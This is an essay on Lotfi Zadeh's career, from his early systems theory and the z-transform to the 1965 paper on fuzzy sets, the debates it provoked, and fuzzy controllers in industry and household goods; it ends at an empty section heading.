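# Lotfi A. Zadeh: his career, fuzzy logic and his views on machine intelligence

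## Education, systems theory and the Berkeley department, 1921–1968

Lotfi A. Zadeh (1921–2017) was an electrical engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, who in 1965 introduced fuzzy sets, classes in which membership is a matter of degree. He was then forty-four, ran his department and had a solid reputation in the theory of circuits and control, which relies on exact equations. He had spent fifteen years making such equations work before he argued for vagueness, and his argument is hard to follow without some idea of what they do.

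### From Baku to Columbia

Zadeh lived in Baku, in Soviet Azerbaijan, until he was ten. His father was a correspondent for Iranian newspapers and his mother was a doctor. In 1931 the family moved to Tehran, and his parents sent him to Alborz College, a school run by American Presbyterian missionaries. In *Lotfi Visions Part 1*, he told Woehr that nobody in his Soviet school would have dared admit to believing in God, and now he had chapel every morning. After a few months, a new law required him to finish elementary school in Iran before he could study under foreigners. He moved to an Iranian school where someone had to wash the walls if a Christian visited. Zadeh concluded that people hold such convictions passionately because they never meet anyone who holds the opposite view.

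In *Interview with Lotfi Zadeh* (Blair, 1994), Zadeh gave a fuller account of his influences. He said the Soviet schools gave him a high regard for science and the belief that one owes something to society, and the missionaries were his models of decency. Most of the professors at the University of Tehran had trained in France, in the tradition of Descartes. They were very precise and expected students to think precisely even about imprecise things. "Fuzzy Logic is like that," he added. Zadeh was seventy-three and reading his theory back into his schooldays, so this account deserves some caution. He did, however, doubt Blair's suggestion that growing up among four languages had shaped his ideas about words.

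Zadeh took his bachelor's degree in electrical engineering in 1942, while Allied troops occupied Iran. According to *Lotfi A. Zadeh* on the engineering-history site ETHW, he earned enough by selling goods to the American Army to continue his studies in the United States. He entered MIT in 1944. Ernst Guillemin, a circuit theorist whom he found inspiring, encouraged him to pursue a doctorate. After finishing his master's degree in 1946, he went to Columbia for the doctorate because his parents had moved to New York, according to three colleagues in the University of California Academic Senate's *Lotfi A. Zadeh*. He finished his Ph.D. under John Ragazzini in 1949 and became a full professor in 1957.

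Zadeh's thesis dealt with electrical networks whose properties change over time. Engineers usually describe a fixed circuit by how much it strengthens or weakens a sine wave of each frequency and how much it delays the wave. If a component changes while the signal is passing through, these effects depend on time as well as frequency. Zadeh worked out how to do frequency analysis for such circuits.

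A year later he and Ragazzini extended the prediction theory of Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics. Part of the problem is to separate a signal from noise. An ideal filter would do this perfectly, passing every frequency up to some limit and none beyond it, but no such filter exists. In a real filter the response falls off smoothly, so a frequency near the limit gets partly through. Zadeh therefore studied optimal filters, which best approximate the signal by some stated criterion. He used statistical criteria at first and later the distance between signals.

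### Sampled data and the z-transform

A control system measures an error, such as the gap between where an antenna points and where it should point, and acts to shrink it. In the simplest case, the error varies smoothly over time. Ragazzini and Zadeh (1952), in *The analysis of sampled-data systems*, dealt with systems in which some part of the control loop receives only pulses or numbers. Their standard model was a switch that closes briefly every T seconds, letting the error through only at those instants. Digital computers work on such sequences. *The Z Transformation* (1959), from Bell Labs, explained that engineers who wanted to put computers into automatic control loops needed mathematics for systems that were partly continuous and partly discrete.

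The z-transform takes a sequence of samples x[0], x[1], x[2] and so on, and makes a single function out of it:

X(z) = x[0] + x[1]z⁻¹ + x[2]z⁻² + …

Here z stands for a complex number, and its power records when each sample arrived. Suppose the switch delivers three readings, 5, 3 and 2, and then only zeros. Their transform is

X(z) = 5 + 3z⁻¹ + 2z⁻².

The function holds the same information as the list. To delay all the readings by one tick of the switch, multiply by z⁻¹.

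The gain comes when the sequence passes through a device. Take one that passes on each reading at full strength immediately and at half strength one tick later. Working out the result by hand means adding up overlapping echoes: first 5; then 3 plus half of 5, which is 5.5; then 2 plus half of 3, which is 3.5; and finally half of 2, which is 1. Mathematicians call this operation convolution. With transforms it becomes one multiplication:

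(5 + 3z⁻¹ + 2z⁻²)(1 + 0.5z⁻¹) = 5 + 5.5z⁻¹ + 3.5z⁻² + z⁻³

The coefficients on the right are the output. Lipton (2017), in *Lotfi Zadeh 1921–2017*, gives the general proof, which takes a few lines.

The z-transform is more useful for systems with feedback, where the output returns as input, than for a series of four terms. If each output is the new reading plus half of the previous output, a single pulse of size 1 produces 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on forever, and the transform writes this endless series as 1/(1 − 0.5z⁻¹). With 1.2 in place of 0.5, the output grows without limit. An engineer can tell the two cases apart from the formula alone by finding the value of z that makes the denominator zero. If its size is below 1, the loop settles down. Eliahu Jury, another member of the Columbia group, devised a stability test for sampled-data systems that still carries his name, according to Columbia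 University's *Systems and Control*.

Ragazzini and Zadeh's 1952 paper deserves credit for putting scattered methods into a form that engineers adopted and still use in digital signal processing. Zadeh's obituarists at Berkeley credit it with introducing the z-transform method, but Ragazzini and Zadeh claimed only to "unify and extend" the use of the Laplace and Fourier transforms. Those transforms do the same job for continuous signals, and others had already applied them to sampled ones. Lipton traces the ideas to the 1940s, to Witold Hurewicz among others, but considers the joint paper the greatest influence on signal processing. The name "z-transform" comes from Columbia in 1952.

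### The state of a system

Meanwhile, Zadeh was becoming less interested in circuits themselves than in what they share with all other systems that have inputs and outputs. In 1954 he wrote an article called "System Theory" for a Columbia student magazine. According to Seising (2011), in *From Electrical Engineering and Computer Science to Fuzzy Languages*, the article describes a system as a black box whose outputs v are a function of its inputs u: v = f(u).

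A vending machine shows what this leaves out. Say a can costs three coins. Put in a coin and a can may drop or it may not, so the same input has different outputs. One could rescue the formula by letting u stand for every coin the machine has ever taken, but that is a great deal to keep track of when all that matters is how many coins have gone in since the last can: none, one or two. That number is the machine's state. In general, the state of a system is the information about it now which, together with its future inputs, fixes its future outputs. Two equations then describe the system:

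s(t+1) = f(s(t), u(t))

y(t) = g(s(t), u(t))

Here s is the state, u the input and y the output (written v in 1954), and t counts the steps. For the vending machine, f moves the state from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and from 2 back to 0 whenever a coin goes in, and leaves it unchanged otherwise. Under g, the machine releases a can only when the state is 2 and a coin goes in. From state 0, three coins in a row take the machine through states 1, 2 and 0, with outputs of nothing, nothing and a can.

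Zadeh's own example, in "From Circuit Theory to System Theory", which he wrote in 1962 for the fiftieth anniversary of the Institute of Radio Engineers, was the Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The input is the symbol under the reading head, the output is an instruction to print a symbol and move the tape, and the state is the machine's internal configuration. Equations of the same form describe a system that changes continuously, such as a pendulum, except that the rate of change of s replaces the next s.

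Soviet mathematicians such as Lev Pontryagin had used state equations before Zadeh, who followed Soviet work and knew this. In the 1962 article he gave Richard Bellman, the inventor of dynamic programming and a close friend, the main credit for bringing state into American optimization theory. Zadeh gave the concept a general form and taught it. In April 1963 he presented it in Cleveland to more than two hundred systems scientists, from engineers to cyberneticians, and that year he and his Berkeley colleague Charles Desoer published *Linear System Theory: The State Space Approach*. In a linear system, the combined effect of two inputs is the sum of their separate effects. The functions f and g then reduce to multiplication by tables of numbers, and an engineer can compute the system's entire future course. ETHW credits the book with laying the foundations of modern systems analysis and control.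 It was a well-known textbook, but that credit is generous given what Bellman and the Soviets had already done.

### Doubts about exact models

In the 1962 article, Zadeh had listed biology, neurophysiology and econometrics among the fields whose attempts at quantitative analysis contributed to system theory. The same equations seemed to apply whatever a system contained. But while he was writing the book with Desoer, he came to feel that classical mathematics could not describe the inputs and outputs of a complex system when information about it was imprecise and incomplete. Seising and Tabacchi print this recollection in *The webbed emergence of fuzzy sets and computer science education*. It comes from an interview in 2000, so hindsight may have made his doubts seem clearer than they were at the time.

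He had trusted set theory and bivalent logic, in which every statement is either true or false. He already knew of alternatives from 1956, when, on leave at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, he attended lectures by Stephen Kleene, who was developing logics with more than two truth values. Back at Columbia he set two doctoral students to work on related problems, Oscar Lowenschuss on switching circuits with more than two levels and Werner Ulrich on error-correcting codes with more than two symbols. These theories were still exact, in that a three-level circuit is at exactly one level at any moment.

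To write a state equation, someone has to specify what s contains and how f changes it. This is straightforward for a circuit, where s consists of the capacitor voltages and coil currents, and f follows from known physical laws. It is harder for an economy, because someone has to decide whether s includes consumer confidence, how to measure it and how it affects investment. Greater numerical precision would not settle these questions. Zadeh told Woehr that people wrongly inferred from the success of mathematics with planetary orbits that it had succeeded equally with economic systems, whose many parts have poorly defined relationships.

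By 1969 Zadeh was writing of systems "too complex or too ill-defined to admit of precise analysis", which describes two different problems. Chess is well defined, and every position has a best move, but it is too complex for any computer to search the whole tree of continuations. The class of tall men is ill-defined, since it has no boundary to find however long one computes. Only the second problem plainly calls for a new kind of set. For the first, an engineer might reasonably ask for a faster machine or a decent approximation. An economist could add that probability theory exists to handle imperfect information. Zadeh answered that the imprecision he had in mind came from classes without sharp boundaries and had nothing to do with chance.

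Some of Zadeh's illustrations were weaker than his argument. He mocked a study that had forecast exactly 1,223 fewer cases of high blood pressure if lead were removed from gasoline. An official of the Association for Computing Machinery who was in the room remarked that scientists agreed with him and that journalists published such numbers. The example supports his criticism of false precision in reporting, but it does not show that a careful model with realistic error margins must fail. Zadeh had no theorem to prove that and relied on his judgement as an engineer about which problems his methods were solving.

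### From EE to EECS

Berkeley had hired Zadeh in 1959 as part of a plan to build up circuits, systems and control in a department best known for electromagnetism and microwaves. Desoer, Donald Pederson and Ernest Kuh came from Bell Labs, and Jury, Arthur Bergen and Zadeh from Columbia. In computing, the department had only two principal figures, Paul Morton and Harry Huskey, and it ran a computer center in Cory Hall.

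Zadeh became chairman in 1963, and his first act was to send the faculty a memo proposing that computer science get the highest priority. The reaction was mixed, and "some influential faculty members objected strongly". He told this story in a 1992 after-dinner talk, whose manuscript Seising and Tabacchi found among his papers. He had written about "thinking machines" as early as 1950, but by his own account he was not a computer person in 1963 and still did not use a computer in 1992. He had, however, seen several universities open departments of system science, his own subject, and all of them decline as computer science took over.

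In 1965 he published his case in "Electrical Engineering at the Crossroads", arguing that electrical engineering departments were so slow to change their courses that they were creating pressure for separate computer science departments. His remedy was Berkeley's new curriculum, which no longer had a large common core and let students choose among three programs (electronics, fields and plasmas; systems, information and control; computer sciences) or take a general one. He had the idea of the fuzzy set during this period, in July 1964. By the time he stepped down in 1968, the department had become Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences. Kuh, his successor, took over a faculty that had "just recently integrated computer science", according to the University of California Academic Senate's *Ernest S. Kuh*.

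Berkeley still got a separate department, in the College of Letters and Science, alongside the program in engineering. Zadeh defended this arrangement in 1968. He argued that computer science was divided, and that automata theorists and logicians would not work comfortably in one unit with hardware designers and systems programmers. The two programs were meant to overlap but differ in emphasis. In an article that year, he rated the degree to which subjects belonged to computer science on a scale from 0 to 1, giving programming languages 1, automata theory 0.8 and mathematical logic 0.6. He noted that automata theory belonged to system theory to about the same degree. He offered the numbers as his estimate of the consensus at the time.

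In ACM's *A. M. Turing Award Oral History Interview*, Richard Karp, a theorist who joined the Letters and Science department in 1968, describes the trouble this overlap caused. The engineering side kept a computer science section of twelve to fifteen faculty, while the small new department tried to define itself through ties to the social sciences and humanities. The differences turned out to be superficial, and the two units duplicated each other. After "very bitter feelings" and personal innuendo, the administration merged the new department back into electrical engineering as a Computer Science Division and put Karp in charge of repairing relations. Computing Research News' *Berkeley Computer Science Division Celebrates 30th Anniversary* (2004) dates the division to the academic year 1973–74.

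Zadeh's two-part solution had lasted about five years. The merger left computer science inside the engineering department, where he had wanted it in his 1963 memo. In 1973 the IEEE, the professional body of electrical engineers, gave him its Education Medal. According to the University of California Academic Senate, the award was largely for his work as chairman.

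## The 1965 paper "Fuzzy Sets"

Zadeh had the idea of fuzzy sets in the summer of 1964, when he was due to give a talk on pattern recognition at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio and then work with Bellman at RAND, the research institute in Santa Monica. A typical problem in pattern recognition is deciding whether an ink mark is the letter R, and many marks are neither clearly an R nor clearly anything else. That July he was attending a conference in New York and staying in his parents' apartment while they were away. A dinner engagement fell through, and he spent the evening alone, thinking about classes without sharp boundaries. "The simple concept of a fuzzy set occurred to me," he wrote in a recollection that Seising quotes.

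Bellman liked the idea at once. The first text to define fuzzy sets was the RAND memorandum *Abstraction and Pattern Classification* (October 1964). Zadeh wrote it, but it also carries the names of Bellman and his collaborator Robert Kalaba. Its summary describes a step-by-step experimental procedure for finding out whether a symbol belongs to a particular set. Zadeh then wrote a more general account, the Berkeley report *Fuzzy Sets*, dated 16 November 1964, which defines a fuzzy set as a class "without a precisely defined criterion of membership". Two weeks later the journal *Information and Control* received a version that defines it as a class with "a continuum of grades of membership". Both versions give each object a grade between 0 and 1, but only the second includes grades in the opening definition.

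Zadeh sent the paper to the journal because he sat on its editorial board, and the journal published it in June 1965. It got one review, which he called "very lukewarm", and he believed that the journal would have rejected it if he hadn't been on the board. He also expected the name to cause trouble. He told Blair that he had considered "soft", "unsharp", "blurred" and "elastic", but found none as accurate as "fuzzy". He was confident enough to consider sealing the paper and his predictions in a dated envelope, to be opened twenty or thirty years later.

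Zadeh recalled that most comments on the paper were skeptical or hostile, except in Japan (quoted in Dzitac, Filip and Manolescu, *Fuzzy Logic Is Not Fuzzy*, 2017). By 1980 other papers had cited it a little over 300 times. By 2011 Google Scholar counted more than 26,000 citations, and by 29 September 2017, three weeks after his death, more than 71,000, according to the University of California Academic Senate. Dzitac and colleagues give almost 100,000 citations for the paper and over 185,000 for all of Zadeh's work. Lipton's figure of "close to 200,000" for this paper alone is therefore probably the total for everything Zadeh wrote.

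### Degrees of membership

Zadeh (1965) starts *Fuzzy Sets* with the class of animals. Dogs and horses are in it, rocks are not, and starfish and bacteria have an "ambiguous status". Zoologists classify starfish as animals, so Zadeh's example of the class of tall men better illustrates ambiguous membership.

Let X be the collection of things under discussion. A fuzzy set A in X has a membership function f_A, which gives each x in X a number f_A(x) from 0 to 1, the degree to which x belongs to A. An ordinary set is the special case in which the only degrees are 0 and 1. For the class of numbers much greater than 1, Zadeh suggested a degree of 0 for 1, 0.01 for 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. He called such a function precise but subjective. Someone else could give 10 a degree of 0.3, and the theory provides no way to determine which value is right.

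Three operations build new fuzzy sets out of old ones:

- Union (A or B): max[f_A(x), f_B(x)]
- Intersection (A and B): min[f_A(x), f_B(x)]
- Complement (not A): 1 − f_A(x)

Suppose Ann is tall to degree 0.7 and young to degree 0.4. Then she is "tall or young" to degree 0.7, "tall and young" to degree 0.4 and "not tall" to degree 0.3. "Tall and not tall" gets the smaller of 0.7 and 0.3, which is 0.3. In ordinary set theory it would get 0, because nothing belongs to both a set and its complement. "Tall or not tall" gets 0.7, but it would get 1 in classical logic, by the law of the excluded middle.

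Many other laws still hold. "Not (tall or young)" comes to 0.3, and so does "not tall and not young", as one of De Morgan's laws requires. Zadeh listed these laws and the distributive laws, and proved them by checking each possible order of the degrees.

Zadeh chose the maximum for the union and the minimum for the intersection because they fit his definition of containment. He defined A as contained in B if no x has a higher degree of membership in A than in B, as the very tall are contained in the tall. The union is then the smallest fuzzy set that contains both A and B, and the intersection is the largest one contained in both. He also compared degrees of membership to the mesh sizes of sieves. The intersection is like two sieves placed one behind the other, where the finer mesh decides what gets through, and the union is like two sieves side by side, where the coarser mesh does.

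Oddly, under the minimum, Ann would be no more "tall and young" if she grew until she was tall to degree 0.9, because her 0.4 for youth would still be the lower of the two degrees. The paper also defines a product of fuzzy sets, which multiplies the degrees and gives Ann 0.28 now and 0.36 after she has grown. Zadeh nevertheless kept the minimum as the meaning of intersection.

Pairs can also be members of a fuzzy set. In the relation "x is much greater than y", Zadeh gave the pair 100 and 10 a degree of 0.7, and 100 and 1 a degree of 1. Two relations can be combined by linking items through a third. Each chain is as strong as its weakest link, and the strongest chain sets the result. If Ann resembles Ben to degree 0.8 and Ben resembles Carl to degree 0.5, the chain through Ben has strength 0.5. If a second chain, through Dora, has links of 0.6 and 0.7, its strength is 0.6. The result for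 Ann and Carl is then 0.6, the higher of the two.

### Separating classes that overlap

Much of the rest of the paper develops geometry for use in pattern recognition. An ordinary set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Zadeh called a fuzzy set convex if every point on the line between any two points has a degree of membership at least as high as the lower of the two endpoints' degrees. The fuzzy set "middle-aged" is convex because membership rises and then falls with age. "Very young or very old" is not, because membership drops in the middle.

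A classical theorem states that a straight boundary can separate any two convex sets that have no point in common. Fuzzy classes usually overlap, so Zadeh asked how well a boundary could separate them. For example, the degree of "short" might fall and the degree of "tall" rise as height increases, with both at 0.3 at 172 centimetres. With a boundary at that height, nobody above it is short, and nobody below it is tall, to a degree of more than 0.3. Moving the boundary either way would put someone on the wrong side to a higher degree, so the degree of separation is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

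In general, let M be the highest degree that any point has in the intersection of two convex fuzzy sets of limited extent. The best straight boundary then achieves a separation of

D = 1 − M.

The main step of the proof reduces the problem to ordinary sets. The points whose degree of membership in A is above M form an ordinary convex set, as do the points whose degree in B is above M. These two sets have no point in common, so the classical theorem gives the boundary between them.

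The theorem is useful only after someone has supplied the membership functions, and the paper contains no data and no procedure for finding them. Voskoglou (2022), in *Fuzziness, Indeterminacy and Soft Sets*, calls the lack of an exact rule for choosing them a serious disadvantage. One person may count everyone over fifty as fully old, and another only those over sixty. Voskoglou requires only that the function agree with common sense, and both of these do. In the heights example, a different observer might draw curves that cross at 0.4, which would make the separation 0.6.

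### Probability and many-valued logic

A degree of membership is a number between 0 and 1, like a probability, but it measures how well a description fits. If Ann belongs to the set of tall people to degree 0.7, measuring her height exactly doesn't change that number, because "tall" fits her only fairly well. But if a stranger behind a door has a 0.7 chance of being over 185 centimetres, measuring the stranger turns the chance into 1 or 0. Zadeh called the notion of a fuzzy set "completely nonstatistical in nature".

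Membership grades also combine differently from probabilities. Under the minimum rule, grades of 0.7 and 0.4 always combine to give 0.4. If two events have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, the probability of both can be anything from 0.1 to 0.4, depending on how the events are connected.

Some critics nevertheless think that probability can represent degrees of membership. Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, suggested that the degree to which a height of 1.80 metres is tall might be the probability that people would call someone tall if they knew only that the person was that height (Elkan, Berenji and colleagues, 1994). *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, where he suggested this, is a printed debate between him and twenty-two other researchers, including Zadeh. If 70 people in 100 call Ann tall, her degree of tallness is 0.7. The minimum rule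 then looks arbitrary. If 40 of the 100 call her young, the number who call her both can be anything from 10 to 40, and it is 40 only if everyone who calls her young also calls her tall.

Zadeh still maintained that this kind of imprecision has nothing to do with chance, and in the 1994 debate he added that probability theory itself needs fuzzy sets. In his example, Z is very likely to be large if X is small, and not likely to be large if X is large. The problem is to find how probable a large Z is if X is medium. Standard methods require exact probabilities and sharply defined classes, and the example has neither. Zadeh proposed adding fuzzy sets to probability theory, though he admitted that nobody yet had an efficient way to compute the answers. His example shows that the same problem can involve both vague words and chance. It does not rule out Elkan's reading, since one could also ask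 people which probabilities they would label "very likely".

Voskoglou reports that the physicist E. T. Jaynes made a more general form of the objection, holding that probability theory is the extension of bivalent logic. Voskoglou answers that probability deals only with randomness. Jaynes would have rejected this, because he applied probability to incomplete knowledge of any kind.

The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz had already introduced truth values between true and false early in the twentieth century, and later a logic with infinitely many of them. He assigned these values to statements, whereas Zadeh assigned objects degrees of membership in a class. A degree of membership easily translates into a degree of truth. If Ann belongs to the class of tall people to degree 0.7, then "Ann is tall" is true to degree 0.7. Zadeh noted the connection to many-valued logic in a footnote, and his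 three references include Kleene's textbook but nothing by Łukasiewicz. Zadeh's contribution was to treat vague classes as mathematical objects, with unions, shapes and boundaries.

*Fuzzy Logic*, by Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera, describes fuzzy logic as a family of many-valued logics that grew out of fuzzy set theory. This is the narrow sense of the term. Zadeh generally used it in a wide sense, for all methods built on fuzzy sets.

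Joseph Goguen, a doctoral student of Zadeh's, replaced the numbers from 0 to 1 with any partially ordered set L, in which some values may not be ranked against each other. In his "L-sets", one house could be more desirable than another for its location and less desirable for its size, without anyone having to combine the two judgments into a single number.

### Elkan's collapse to two values

Elkan's better-known objection concerns fuzzy logic in the narrow sense. In *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (1993), an earlier version of the article that opened the debate, he claimed that the system reduces to two-valued logic. He took the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and added a fourth, that logically equivalent statements must have equal degrees of truth.

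Classical logic has several ways of writing "if A then B". One is "not (A and not B)", and another is "B or (not A and not B)". Let A have degree 0.3 and B degree 0.4:

not (A and not B) = 1 − min(0.3, 0.6) = 0.7

B or (not A and not B) = max(0.4, min(0.7, 0.6)) = 0.6

The fourth rule requires these to be equal, so A and B cannot have the degrees 0.3 and 0.4. The same conflict arises whenever A's degree is lower than B's and both are below 0.5. Elkan repeated the argument with A and B exchanged or negated, and showed that B must have either the same degree as A or 1 minus that degree. If even one statement is fully true, every other statement must therefore be fully true or fully false.

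The theorem is correct, and Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, two French specialists in fuzzy logic, had published a similar one years earlier. The dispute was about the fourth rule. Zadeh answered that Elkan's equivalence implicitly contains the law of the excluded middle. In classical logic one can add "and (B or not B)" to any statement, because "B or not B" is always true. In the example it has degree 0.6, and adding it lowers the 0.7 to 0.6, which accounts for the discrepancy.

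Dubois and Prade also thought Elkan's view of equivalence too strong. In *Can We Enforce Full Compositionality in Uncertainty Calculi?* (1994), they distinguished partial truth from uncertainty about statements that are simply true or false. The degrees of the parts can determine the degree of the whole for partial truth, but not always for uncertainty. In an example of uncertainty from Elkan, a melon shows signs of being red inside, with strength 0.5, and green outside, with strength 0.8. The minimum rule rates the evidence for a watermelon at 0.5, although the two signs support each other and should together count for more. This is a good argument against using the minimum to combine evidence, but not against using it for partial truth. Elkan doubted that partial truth and uncertainty were so clearly distinct.

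His theorem does not refute the 1965 paper, which never adopted the fourth rule. But without that rule, some simplifications that are valid in classical logic change the result. A coach might have two rules: pick anyone who is tall and young, and pick anyone who is tall and not young. Classical logic lets the coach merge them into "pick anyone who is tall". For Ann the two rules hold to degrees 0.4 and 0.6, so she qualifies to degree 0.6 under the pair but 0.7 under the merged rule. Anyone who simplifies a large collection of fuzzy rules therefore has to check that each simplification is still valid.

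Defining "and" differently does not remove the problem. One alternative adds the two degrees and subtracts 1, with 0 as the lowest result. It gives "tall and not tall" the classical value of 0, but it makes Ann "tall and tall" only to degree 0.4.

In the debate that Elkan and colleagues published, B. Chandrasekaran, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found it formally reasonable to give up classical equivalence but expected the resulting system to be hard to work with. Elkan conceded that simple controllers avoid the difficulty because they do not chain inferences. In *On Elkan's theorems* (2007), Bělohlávek and Klir were still trying to clarify what he had proved.

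### Lakoff and natural language

Zadeh had expected psychologists, economists and linguists to take up fuzzy sets, and the Berkeley linguist George Lakoff did. In a discussion at Stanford, Lakoff heard about experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who theorized that people classify things by comparing them with a typical example. A robin, say, is a more typical bird than a penguin. Someone in the discussion mentioned Zadeh, and the two men met in 1971 or 1972.

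Zadeh had already proposed that the meaning of a word such as "red" is a fuzzy set of things. Lakoff used this idea to study hedges, which are words such as "very" and "sort of" that adjust a description. Seising credits Lakoff's paper on hedges with the term "fuzzy logic". In 1972, influenced by Lakoff, Zadeh treated a hedge as an operation on a fuzzy set. For example, if Ann is tall to degree 0.7 and "very" squares the degree, she is very tall to degree 0.49.

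Lakoff later changed his mind. "It doesn't work for real natural languages," he told Seising, though he thought it did work in traditional computer systems. His criticism carries more weight than an outsider's because he had tried to build a theory of meaning on it. A borderline case shows one of the difficulties. If Ben is tall to degree 0.5, the minimum rule assigns 0.5 to both "Ben is tall and Ben is tall" and "Ben is tall and Ben is not tall", because it uses only the degrees of the two parts, which are all 0.5. A listener would probably take the first sentence as a clumsy repetition and the second as a contradiction, or as a way of saying that Ben is of middling height.

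## Fuzzy rules, soft computing and recognition

*Outline of a New Approach to the Analysis of Complex Systems* (Zadeh, 1973) brought fuzzy sets into engineering, although it was mostly about people. In it, Zadeh developed his doubts about exact models of economies and other "humanistic" systems, whose behaviour depends on human judgement, into what he called the principle of incompatibility. According to this principle, as a system becomes more complex, it gets harder to make statements about it that are both precise and significant, until precision and significance "become almost mutually exclusive characteristics".

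For example, "employment will probably fall a little" is a safer forecast than "employment will fall by 0.37 per cent". But Zadeh gave no way to find the point at which precision stops being useful. Weather forecasting is also a difficult case for the principle, because forecasts have become both more precise and more useful even though the atmosphere is extremely complex. The principle still covers the weather, which involves no human judgement, because Zadeh extended it to any system of comparable complexity.

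### Rules made of words

Zadeh's alternative was to describe such systems in words. A linguistic variable is one whose values are words, each standing for a fuzzy set. Age, for example, can take the value "young" instead of 30. In the 1973 paper everyone up to 25 is young to degree 1, and after that the degree is

1 / (1 + ((age − 25)/5)²).

This gives "young" a degree of 0.5 at age 30 and 0.2 at age 35. "Very" squares the degree, so a thirty-year-old is "very young" to degree 0.25 and "not very young" to degree 0.75. A few basic words and rules for combining them therefore produce a large vocabulary.

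A fuzzy rule connects two such variables, as in "if x is small, then y is very large." Several rules together can replace the function f in a state equation when nobody knows how to write f down.

Suppose a fan has two rules. If the room is warm, run at speed 40; if it is hot, run at speed 80. At 27°C the room is warm to degree 0.6 and hot to degree 0.4. Both rules apply, each in proportion to its degree:

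(0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 80) / (0.6 + 0.4) = 56

If the degrees at 28°C are 0.4 and 0.6, the speed rises to 64. The two fuzzy rules change the speed gradually, whereas a controller with a single threshold would jump from 40 to 80. Someone who has never studied control theory can write these rules.

This is a simplified scheme, because the speeds in the rules are exact numbers. In the method named after Ebrahim Mamdani, an electrical engineer at Queen Mary College in London, the outputs are fuzzy sets too. Let the graph of "medium speed" be a triangle that starts at speed 20, peaks at 40 and ends at 60, and let "high speed" have the same shape around 80. The controller cuts the first triangle off at height 0.6 and the second at 0.4. It then takes the centre of their combined area, like the balance point of a piece of cardboard. The two areas are 16.8 and 12.8, so the speed is

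(16.8 × 40 + 12.8 × 80) / (16.8 + 12.8) ≈ 57.3.

Shrinking the triangles to those heights instead of cutting them would give 56 again. Engineers choose between the methods and set the triangles' widths by trial and error.

### The steam engine

Mamdani came to fuzzy rules through research on machines that learn, as Brian Gaines recounts in *Living in an Uncertain Universe*. Gaines had found that verbal instructions helped both human trainees and learning machines to master a difficult control task. In 1971 Mamdani asked his student Sedrak Assilian to repeat this with real equipment, a small steam engine whose behaviour was non-linear and changed over time. Gaines examined the resulting thesis.

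Learning from scratch failed because the engine ran out of water before the machine had learned anything useful, according to *From Fuzzy Logic to Expert Systems* (Gaines and Shaw, 1985). Assilian therefore had to give the machine some initial instructions. Zadeh's paper, which Mamdani had read soon after it came out, offered a way to translate them from words into numbers.

The controller regulated the engine's pressure and speed by adjusting the heat and the throttle. Assilian defined eight terms, such as "positive big", and wrote rules from his own experience of running the engine. One rule was roughly to cut the heat sharply if the pressure was far too high and not falling quickly. He ran the engine to find where control was poor and changed the rules there, but not the fuzzy sets.

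The rules were meant only as a starting point for learning, but they compared favourably with a carefully tuned PID controller. This standard industrial controller responds to the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. When the learning machine took over from the rules, it found only worse strategies. Mamdani and Assilian published the work in 1975 as *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller*, and called the result "far better than expected".

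It was still one laboratory engine, and Assilian had adjusted the rules to suit it. Gaines soon showed that probability logic, applied to the same verbal rules, gave the same control policy. He and Mamdani were impressed that a person could instruct a controller in words and get good results, and neither thought the choice of logic important.

The results of a trial at a British Steel plant were less impressive. The plant baked iron ore and coke into material for blast furnaces, and the mixture needed the right amount of water to let air through. Two company researchers, Carter and Hague, reported the trial in *Discrete Systems and Fuzzy Reasoning*, a workshop volume edited by Mamdani and Gaines (1976). Compared with manual control, the fuzzy controller reduced variation in the mixture's permeability by 40 per cent in one run, 23 per cent in another, and 38 per cent after some adjustment.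 The plant's existing controller achieved 33 per cent in a similar trial and usually between 20 and 40. Fuzzy control clearly worked on a noisy industrial process, but it was hardly better than the existing controller, and Hague said it cost more.

Cement kilns suited fuzzy control better, because people were already running them by rules of this kind. A training manual for kiln operators, quoted by Gaines and Shaw, tells them to increase the fuel rate when the temperature of the burning zone is "slightly low". In 1980 the Copenhagen firm F. L. Smidth put a kiln under fuzzy control. The mathematician Ian Stewart, who mentions this in a lecture, thought Zadeh's mathematics had been easy to apply because it was simple. Stewart (1995) called its immediate implications trivial exercises for a student.

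### Sendai and the household

In Japan, interest had been growing since the late 1960s. In *Lotfi Visions Part 2*, a conversation with Woehr, Zadeh recalled that about twenty Japanese researchers came to a joint symposium in Berkeley in 1974. In 1979 Hitachi began work on an automatic train controller for the new subway in Sendai, which opened in 1987. Before the authorities approved the controller, the engineers ran 300,000 simulations and, by Zadeh's count, 2,000 real journeys.

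Unlike the fan in the example above, the train controller predicted what would happen next for each power or brake setting it could choose. It then rated the predictions by fuzzy standards of safety, comfort, energy use, running time and stopping accuracy, and picked the best setting. A conventional controller followed a fixed speed pattern and needed frequent corrections, which made the ride less smooth. In slides for a workshop, Togai (1990) credited the fuzzy system with stopping three times as accurately, changing power settings half as often and using 10 per cent less power. Masaki Togai's company sold fuzzy technology, so these are a vendor's figures. Some of the gain may have come from predicting and weighing several goals at once, which a controller can do without fuzzy sets.

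Fuzzy logic then spread to household goods. Zadeh considered a 1987 Panasonic shower head the first such product, and by the early 1990s there were fuzzy cameras, washing machines, vacuum cleaners and rice cookers. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries started designing a fuzzy air conditioner in April 1988 and had it in production eighteen months later. It used fifty rules, took the temperature error and its change as inputs, and scaled down its output sets instead of cutting off their tops. According to Togai, it cut power use by 24 per cent.

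In 1965 Zadeh had uses in linguistics and the social and biological sciences in mind, as he recalled in Computer Design's *Fuzzy Logic Is Anything but Fuzzy* (1992). Later he foresaw industrial and traffic control, but he told Woehr that even in 1986 he would not have thought of washing machines or microwave ovens. In 1994 he still found it "somewhat of a mystery" that so few social scientists had taken an interest, according to an interview that Seising quotes. One likely reason is that social scientists can rarely test a rule quickly. Assilian could see within minutes whether a rule worked, and change it, while an economist with fuzzy rules about inflation may wait years for a result and cannot run the same year again.

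### Kalman and Kahan

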